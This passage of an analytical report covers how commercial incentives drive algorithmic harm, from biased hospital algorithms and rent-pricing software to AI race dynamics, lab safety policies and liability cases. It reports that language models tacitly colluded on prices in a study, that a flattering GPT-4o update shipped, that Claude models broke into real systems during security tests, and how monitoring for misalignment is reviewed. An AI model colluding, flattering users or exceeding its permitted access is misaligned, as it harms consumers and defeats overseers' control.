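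A simulation estimated the effect on selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, information no program would have in advance.

A more realistic test produced a smaller change. The researchers trained three new algorithms on the same hospital's data, varying only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients that each algorithm ranked highest.

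| What the algorithm predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, but it also found fewer of the most expensive patients. A buyer that judged products by how well they predicted total cost would have rejected the fairer one. The Society of Actuaries had measured accuracy by cost prediction when it compared ten leading algorithms.

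However, total cost may not have been the best target even for a buyer that wanted to save money. The programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase some other costs, such as primary care. An algorithm that predicted avoidable costs would have suited such a buyer better and selected more Black patients. Some of the harm may therefore have come from choosing a convenient target that did not serve the buyer especially well either.

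Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation in which patients with similar scores were chosen at random. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

The developer's response is evidence against deliberate harm. When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the company, it repeated their analysis on nearly 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The researchers and the company then tried an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the same inputs and training method, and this cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

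These figures describe a product as it worked about a decade ago, so they can't show how hospitals choose patients now. The developer and the researchers planned to build better health predictions into a later version. In 2024, the US health department issued a rule that bars hospitals and insurers receiving federal funds from discriminating through decision-support tools. The rule gives them a reason to ask suppliers what a tool predicts, but it doesn't require them to use tools that predict illness instead of cost.

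### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

In the dispute over nH Predict, an insurer allegedly benefited from the program's mistakes. The program estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home. Its developer, naviHealth, became part of UnitedHealth, so the developer and the deployer belong to the same company.

In November 2023, the estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. Both patients had Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of US public health insurance for older people. The estates allege that UnitedHealth used prediction software to override doctors and stop paying for care that patients still needed. They also allege that the company knew the software was wrong 90% of the time, because patients who appealed against refusals usually won.

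UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says the program is a guide that helps staff and families plan care, and that decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. The news site STAT reported in November 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the program's prediction. If that report is accurate, the program had much more influence than a guide would.

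The 90% figure does not measure the program's overall error rate, because only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, according to the lawsuit. That would mean two appeals per 1,000 refusals, probably from people with unusually strong cases or families able to help them. Even if both succeeded, nobody would know how many of the other 998 refusals were wrong. The low appeal rate would also mean that UnitedHealth rarely had to pay for a mistaken refusal. The insurer in the opening example preferred the worse program under the same condition.

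In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrode them, but allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true. Deciding that would require evidence of how staff used the predictions and what happened to patients who never appealed.

### How RealPage recommended rents

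RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that helps landlords set rents. Its products YieldStar and AI Revenue Management collected data from the systems landlords use to manage leases and payments, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy figures. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the products used landlords' confidential data to recommend rents to their competitors. A third product, Lease Rent Options (LRO), relied on data that landlords entered themselves.

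AI Revenue Management predicted how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for a flat in a particular building and how likely existing tenants were to renew their leases. It combined these predictions with other information to estimate supply and demand, then recommended a price. Landlords could reject the price, but managers reportedly accepted 80% to 90% of recommendations (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026, *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*).

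The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property management companies to the case in January 2025. The department alleged that landlords had unlawfully agreed to share confidential information through RealPage and to use software that aligned their rents. It also accused RealPage of monopolising, or trying to monopolise, the market for this kind of software.

The department and RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025. The main terms treat training a model differently from using it to recommend a rent.

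| Part of the business | What the Justice Department alleged | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | The software used competitors' confidential data | It may use only the owner's own confidential data and public data, with narrow exceptions |
| Training the models | RealPage used competitors' confidential data | Such data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from an active lease |
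| Limits on price changes | Recommendations could exceed a price ceiling but not fall below a price floor | The limits must be symmetrical, and each landlord must set its own |
| Meetings of users | Competing landlords discussed pricing strategies and confidential market trends | RealPage may not hold or assist such discussions |

Under one exception, data from a building in another metropolitan area can be used for a new building. RealPage must also pay for a monitor, initially for three years. The settlement lasts seven years, but the government can end it after four.

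A federal judge approved RealPage's antitrust settlement with the Justice Department in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The settlement did not require RealPage to admit wrongdoing (WSOC-TV) or pay damages (Rico, 2025). RealPage's lawyer denied that the company had done anything wrong (National Mortgage Professional, *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*).

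A federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for tenants in separate lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Some government cases continue. A group of states wants to pursue RealPage despite the federal deal, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. In the District of Columbia, a judge has cancelled a March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

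The federal settlement changes the software, but landlords still want the same thing from it. The software can still use rents that competitors advertise publicly, and its developer can still train its models on old confidential data. Whether rents fall depends on how much the newer confidential data and the removed features were raising them.

### What the software did to rents

Pricing software can raise rents without any coordination among landlords. A landlord who learns how demand has changed will charge more if it has risen and less if it has fallen. Calder-Wang and Kim tried to separate this effect from coordination, using rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They used conference surveys, company announcements and social media profiles to identify which management companies had adopted the software.

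During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings whose landlords used the software had lower rents and fewer empty flats than similar buildings. During the recovery, they had higher rents and more empty flats. The lower rents in the recession are good evidence that the software helped landlords respond to the market, because coordination alone would not have lowered them.

Landlords also have a reason to coordinate, because each loses fewer tenants from a rent increase if the others raise rents too. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that a typical building loses about 3.3% of its tenants if it alone raises rents by 1%. If all the large apartment buildings in their data raise rents by 1% together, they lose only about 1.3%, since tenants have fewer places to go.

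The researchers tested for coordination by calculating what each building's running costs would have to be if landlords set rents independently, and if users of the same software maximised their combined profits. If an assumption is correct, unexplained changes in the costs calculated under it should not follow factors that affect only how much landlords can charge. For 2009 to 2017, the data fitted the assumption that users of the same software maximised their combined profits better than the assumption that they set rents independently. The test found no clear coordination between users of RealPage's software and users of LRO, which RealPage did not own until December 2017. For 2018 and 2019, the evidence for full coordination among all RealPage customers was not statistically significant, although the data still favoured some coordination over none.

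Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of each flat in 2019. Across the 4.2 million flats where landlords use the software, that is $105 million a month, or about $1.26 billion a year, though the paper gives $1.5 billion. As a rough comparison, the $360 million in settlements equals less than four months of the added rent.

In *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), the White House Council of Economic Advisers also tried to isolate the effect of coordination. Its estimate was much higher, at $70 a month per flat, or more than $3.8 billion in 2023, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. Part of the gap may come from how many landlords each estimate treats as coordinating. Calder-Wang and Kim's figure rises to $53 if they assume all of RealPage's customers, including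 those using LRO, maximised their profits together.

Three other economists, Luke Froeb, Steven Tschantz and Daniel Sokol, think landlords had little to gain from coordinating because most apartment buildings are nearly full. If one landlord raises the rent, they argue in an article published by PYMNTS, a full building next door can't take many of the tenants who want to leave, so the first landlord can charge a high rent even without the neighbour's cooperation. This would help explain why the $25 estimate is fairly small, but it doesn't show that the effect is zero.

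Sharing information might also change rents even if every landlord acts alone. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, propose a way to distinguish this from collusion, but their preliminary abstract gives no estimates. Tenants pay the higher rent in either case, so the distinction matters more to courts than to them. Calder-Wang and Kim say they could not see inside the algorithms, so they can't explain how coordination arose or judge whether it was legal.

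### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

RealPage's customers shared a supplier, but pricing algorithms may not need one to avoid competing. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had simple learning algorithms set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Each algorithm tried different prices and gradually favoured those that had earned the most profit. The algorithms could respond to the previous round's prices, but they couldn't communicate with each other and were not programmed to collude.

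The algorithms usually learned to charge more than they would have under normal competition. They also learned to respond to price cuts in a way that kept prices high. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then gradually returned to the higher level. The price cut brought a short-term gain followed by a loss, which removed the incentive to keep undercutting.

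This took hundreds of thousands of rounds in a simple and stable market. Real companies face changing demand and new competitors, and few could go through so much trial and error. But Calder-Wang and Kim cite a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues that found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. After stations adopted pricing algorithms, prices rose where two stations competed but not where a station had no competitor. If the algorithms had only helped stations understand their customers better, prices should have risen in both kinds of market.

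Language models can reach high prices much faster because they are already trained when they start setting prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer asked models to set prices for competing firms and maximise long-run profit. The models quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions changed how high those prices were. An instruction that seems harmless could therefore raise a company's prices, and its customers would have no way to tell why they were paying more.

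### A public agency that made a similar mistake

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows that an institution with no shareholders can still harm a minority through a badly designed system. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority, which paid the benefits, used an algorithm to score applications by the risk that they were incorrect, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the algorithm treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor.

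The officials received no explanation of why an application had a high score. Parents who had made small mistakes, such as leaving out a signature, could lose their benefits and have to repay everything they had received, often tens of thousands of euros. Strict rules and the officials who enforced them made the repayments this harsh, but the algorithm helped determine which families faced those rules. The scandal affected tens of thousands of families, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

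Like the hospital algorithm, the system used a convenient measure that was only loosely related to what it was supposed to find. It treated incorrect forms as a sign of fraud, much as the hospital algorithm treated low spending as a sign of good health. Obermeyer and colleagues note that non-profit hospitals and government agencies also used algorithms that predicted costs, so the desire for profit can't fully explain that choice either.

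Public bodies can also have financial reasons to keep a harmful system. According to Amnesty, the Dutch tax authority had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its anti-fraud work. It also kept pursuing parents after the national ombudsman criticised its treatment of them in 2017.

The profit motive does most to explain a harm when the buyer gains from it. The developer of the health algorithm could change what it predicts and still sell it to the same hospitals. RealPage has less freedom to change its software, because landlords buy it to increase their revenue. If coordination did add $25 a month to the average rent, removing it would save tenants that amount on average and make the software less valuable to landlords.

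## How competition affects safety testing and internal objections

A developer deciding whether to drop a profitable feature or spend another month on tests has to consider its rivals. If a rival goes ahead, the careful company may lose customers while the public gets the harmful product anyway. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this problem with a small mathematical model. The model is about a race to build the first extremely powerful AI, but ordinary releases involve the same trade-off between care and speed.

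### A race in which safety costs speed

In a model of a race to build AI, each of *n* teams has a level of capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Because only the winner's precautions affect this risk, a careful team that comes second does not reduce it.

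A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*. Cutting corners gains a team little when *µ* is large, but when *µ* is small, the teams are close together and one that cuts corners can easily overtake another.

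Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If this is greater than 1, they choose complete safety. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

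With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, each team chooses s = ½ and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team still wins half the time, as it would if both had chosen complete safety, but the project is worth half as much to each. Even so, if both teams were at complete safety, either would benefit from cutting safety slightly, because its expected gain from a better chance of winning would be about twice its expected loss from the added risk of disaster.

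The outcome changes if teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability, *x*, chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. If everyone's capability is public, the leader only needs to be fast enough to discourage the runner-up from trying to overtake. If the leader has a capability advantage of Δ and chooses safety level s, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ to overtake. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up. The leader therefore sets s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 70%.

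Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall chance of disaster:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster when µ is small | When µ is larger |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − µ/(en), for µ < en | 0 |
| Its own capability | 1 − µn/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)], for µ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)], for µ < e | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] |

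Putting numbers into these formulas gives:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | µ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6 | 0% | 2% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 6 | 0% | 0.5% | 19% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, except in the last two rows, where teams know only their own capability and µ is large. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

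In this model, teams that know no one's capability, including their own, are never more dangerous than teams that have this information. However, the third and fourth rows show that when enmity is moderate and µ is small, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that danger keeps rising as teams learn more about themselves and each other. Public knowledge is most dangerous when it reveals that two teams are nearly equal in capability.

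These results depend on strong assumptions: there is one prize, precautions do nothing except slow a team down, and the teams face no regulator and can't make a binding agreement. AI companies release new models every few months, and the one in second place still has customers, so losing matters less, much as it would with a lower e. But the model is too optimistic about ordinary products, because its teams suffer fully from any disaster they cause. A company whose chatbot makes users lose sleep bears little of that harm, so it has less reason to be careful than any team in the model.

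### Deadlines, staff and money

Managers determine a company's level of safety, s, indirectly when they set launch dates and divide up staff and computing power.

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling very capable AI and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI disbanded the team that month.

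Two months later, the *Washington Post* reported, citing people familiar with the process, that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of the original GPT-4o into about a week to meet its launch date. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had not cut corners on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In 2025, OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update despite some testers' unease, which suggests that a vague objection is unlikely to stop a launch that otherwise looks ready.

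Former employees may have grievances, and most saw only part of what happened. They may also have had reasons to keep quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to cancel the vested shares of former staff who criticised it. The company dropped those terms after press reports and said it had never taken anyone's shares back. So former employees' silence before the change is poor evidence that they were satisfied.

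Anthropic has recently moved staff towards safety work. According to company figures reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), it reassigned dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Jacob Coxon, a former employee who resigned over safety concerns, spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading in November. Several prominent safety researchers have also broken with the company, and some of them argue that it has pushed the industry closer to AI that builds its own successors.

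Money adds pressure even if no investor asks anyone to skip a test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from Anthropic's share prospectus that the company had about $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. It can easily afford a short delay, but it has to keep growing to pay for that computing power. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as Anthropic telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI.

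### What safety policies allow when a rival is careless

The leading developers publish policies on which safeguards a model needs before they train or release it. These policies also allow for the possibility that a competitor won't use similar safeguards.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework stated that OpenAI might relax its own safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

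Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework was vaguer. Whether the company adopted the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Anthropic used to promise that it would not train or release models beyond certain levels of capability without the required safeguards, with an exception if a rival had gone ahead. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, dropping the core of that promise and separating what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the careless ones would set the pace. It has since changed the policy again, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons.

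Each company can reasonably argue that if attackers can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, holding back a similar one may protect very few people. But if one company relaxes its safeguards, a second can cite the first to justify doing the same, and a third can cite both. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams could reach the dangerous equilibrium this way, through small cuts to safety made in response to each other. OpenAI's conditions would slow that process, since the company must announce any change and keep its safeguards stronger than those of the rival it is responding to. Google DeepMind's wording contained no such conditions. All three companies decide for themselves whether their exception applies.

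### Trusts, foundations and public benefit companies

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's share prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This status gives outsiders little protection, because Delaware law doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the balance. A company can also give up the status, as xAI did in 2024.

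Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more direct power. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, and they can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. On most other shareholder votes, the founders control 50.1% of the vote through a single special share. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Many employees own Anthropic shares, so the people who could overrule the trust on safety may have money at stake.

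The trust has used its power to appoint directors, including the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. It would face a harder test if the trustees wanted to stop a release and the founders didn't. Anthropic's recent delay did not test this, because its chief executive presents the delay as the company's own decision.

In November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing him of not being consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The board had not cited safety as its reason, but in a safety dispute, too, a board's legal right to remove a chief executive can be hard to use when the whole staff can move to another company.

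In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors and received about 26% of its shares. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release. But at the time of the restructuring, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and the foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion. If a delay lowers the share price, the foundation has less to spend on its charitable work. Anthropic's trust doesn't have that conflict because its shares carry no financial rights. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary company with no equivalent trust or foundation.

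### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a model's training. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

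Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones) because its filters against misuse were not good enough, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that by September both Anthropic and OpenAI had reported slowing some of their training for safety.

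Amodei accepts that commercial competition can lower standards, but he thinks an opposing force, which he calls the "Race to the Top", is also strong. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

This challenges the racing model's assumption that safety only slows a team down. Suppose good safety practices attract enough talented staff to make up for half the slowdown they cause. In the example with two teams that know nothing about capabilities, both would then choose complete safety. But Anthropic is also an extra competitor. Without the recruiting benefit, adding a third team to that example lowers safety from ½ to ⅓. Safety would exceed ½ with three teams only if the benefit made up for more than a third of the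 slowdown for every team. Amodei's recruits are evidence that safety practices attract some talent, but nobody has measured how much of the slowdown this offsets.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic draws others into the race for capability as well as the race for safety. He adds that a company doesn't need to be in the lead to set an example. Amodei partly agrees, writing that the strategy works without a lead, but less powerfully.

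Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining is delayed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says this is probably a slight underestimate. Both views can be right, since a delay that sets Anthropic back by weeks against its rivals may postpone dangerous capabilities by only days. The estimate also doesn't measure the main purpose of the delay, which is to improve security and alignment before training starts in January. The resulting model may be safer even if it arrives almost as soon.

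The forecasters expect more from another of Anthropic's experiments, in which it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. They estimate that, if this continued throughout the period of rapid progress they foresee, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) similarly estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, but it uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so the two estimates are not independent.

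Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small" without a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. If Lifland is right, no delay that one company can sustain will be long enough.

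Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced a training delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading is weak evidence that markets reward caution, particularly as rumours of a major Anthropic breakthrough in breaking encryption had spread over the weekend. Still, the rise counts against the idea that shareholders will always demand speed.

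### Whether outsiders can check

A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked how anyone could tell a real pause from a convenient one. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and already planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That is plausible, but it depends on an employee being willing to risk their career.

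METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had raised its rating of that risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought that "low" was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

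METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but rejected much of the support for it. If the risk is low because the model's capabilities are limited, it could rise with the next model even if the safeguards stay the same. METR's reviewers had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of the report, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

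The review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR could judge the company's reasoning but couldn't check the data behind it. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions did not change. But a company that can block a review may influence what reviewers write even if it never uses that power.

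Anthropic has since loosened its control. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), Anthropic gave six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team from October, and had no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data as well as the internal report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

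Preparing for outside scrutiny has also helped Anthropic find an incident it had missed. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while gathering material for METR, staff discovered a set of transcripts the search had left out, which contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

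In the racing model, sharing information could be harmful, because teams that discover they are nearly level take more risks. Rivals can already read METR's published estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But the model covers only knowledge of capability. Proof that a competitor is keeping its safeguards in place could lead a company to take fewer risks, because it would have less reason to fear that caution will make it lose the race.

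Access alone won't provide that proof. Cotra points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and that companies seldom make safety claims precise enough to test. METR's staff could probably confirm from Anthropic's records whether pretraining waited until January, but they would find it harder to judge whether it should start then. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay "if we are not satisfied" with its progress, which leaves the company to set the standard.

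## What courts and regulators have done about harmful design

Developers can lower the safety standards they set for themselves, but courts and regulators can hold them to standards they did not choose. Criminal liability mostly depends on intent to do wrong, though, and nobody at the imaginary chatbot company meant for users to lose sleep or friends. Those users would need a legal claim that doesn't depend on intent.

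### Liability without intent

American plaintiffs mostly use four claims of this kind.

| Claim | What the plaintiff has to show | What it gives a company a reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company failed to take reasonable care, and this caused harm | Take reasonable precautions |
| Defective design | The product's design was unsafe and caused harm, even if the company was careful | Make the product safer or withdraw it |
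| Failure to warn | The company didn't tell users about a risk it knew of or should have known of | Add warnings |
| Deception of consumers | The company's statements were likely to mislead ordinary customers | Change the product or change the statements |

In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand put the idea behind negligence into a formula. A company is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden, *B*, is smaller than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

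B < P × L

In the earlier example of the retention features, weakening them from x = 5 to x = 3 would cost the company $4 million a year and prevent $8 million of harm to other people, so keeping them at 5 is negligent. Weakening them further, from 3 to 2, would cost $5 million and prevent only $4 million of harm, so a company that stops at 3 has taken enough care. It owes nothing for the remaining $12 million of harm, whereas a charge on the features would make it pay for that harm.

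A negligence rule can work even if many victims never get to court. Suppose a company that keeps x above 3 has a probability *q* of having to pay for all the harm. The most it can expect to make is (5 − 2q)² million dollars a year, compared with 21 million if it stays at 3. Staying at 3 is therefore more profitable once *q* exceeds about 0.21. At lower probabilities, the company makes more by keeping the features strong and risking liability. Juries don't have figures like these, and may set the standard too high or too low.

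A claim of defective design can be easier to prove. Under one California test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This helps outsiders because the company usually holds the best evidence. But these rules developed for physical products such as cars and ladders, and technology companies dispute whether they apply to software.

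State attorneys general, who enforce consumer law, often accuse companies of deception. They generally don't have to prove intent, but a company may be able to satisfy them by no longer calling the product safe.

A company can owe more in damages if it knew about the harm. California allows punitive damages for "malice", which can include conscious disregard for other people's safety. This standard is close to wilful indifference. It gives companies another reason not to investigate harm, since a plaintiff could use the results in court.

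### Why plaintiffs attack autoplay

Suppose a teenager stays up until 3 a.m. watching other users' videos on a platform. If her lawyers blame the videos, the platform can rely on Section 230, which bars American courts from treating it as the publisher of what other people post. Her lawyers can instead blame autoplay, which the platform designed, and argue that it would have kept her up whatever the videos were about.

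The platform can reasonably reply that autoplay wouldn't hold anyone's attention if there were nothing to watch, so a complaint about design is really a complaint about content. This argument is stronger for a recommendation algorithm, which chooses what people see, than for a notification sent in the middle of the night.

California trial judges have mostly sided with the plaintiffs, though higher courts may disagree. In November 2025, one judge ruled that social media companies must face trial despite Section 230, according to *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025). Another tentatively ruled that TikTok must face the state's claims about addictive features, Bloomberg Law reported in February 2026 in *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge*.

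Challenging a product's design also addresses the company's incentive more directly. Autoplay earns money by lengthening sessions, and removing one harmful video would not change that.

### The K.G.M. verdict

A Los Angeles jury considered these arguments in the case of K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman. She said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that TikTok and Snapchat's owner, Snap, settled with her before the trial for undisclosed sums. Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, went to trial.

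On 25 March 2026, after a five-week trial, a jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in causing the plaintiff's harm, though not necessarily the only or the main one. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay, which they said led to longer and less intentional use. YouTube argued, among other things, that it is not a social media platform.

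The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, denied both companies' requests for a new trial in early June, and both filed notices of appeal in July. They had not yet submitted their arguments, but during the trial both had repeatedly questioned whether the case intruded on Section 230. If an appeals court finds that it did, the decision could overturn the verdict and weaken thousands of similar lawsuits.

Six million dollars is too little to change how Meta or Google designs anything. The threat is the other cases, since 2,000 verdicts of that size would cost $12 billion. Damages on that scale could make a company pay for much of the harm it causes, but only years later. K.G.M. started using the apps as a child and was an adult by the time the jury decided her case. Companies also can't learn from a verdict which design would be acceptable. One cautious company might drop autoplay, while another might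 remove features that teenagers find useful because its lawyers can't tell which are safe to keep.

### What Meta agreed to change

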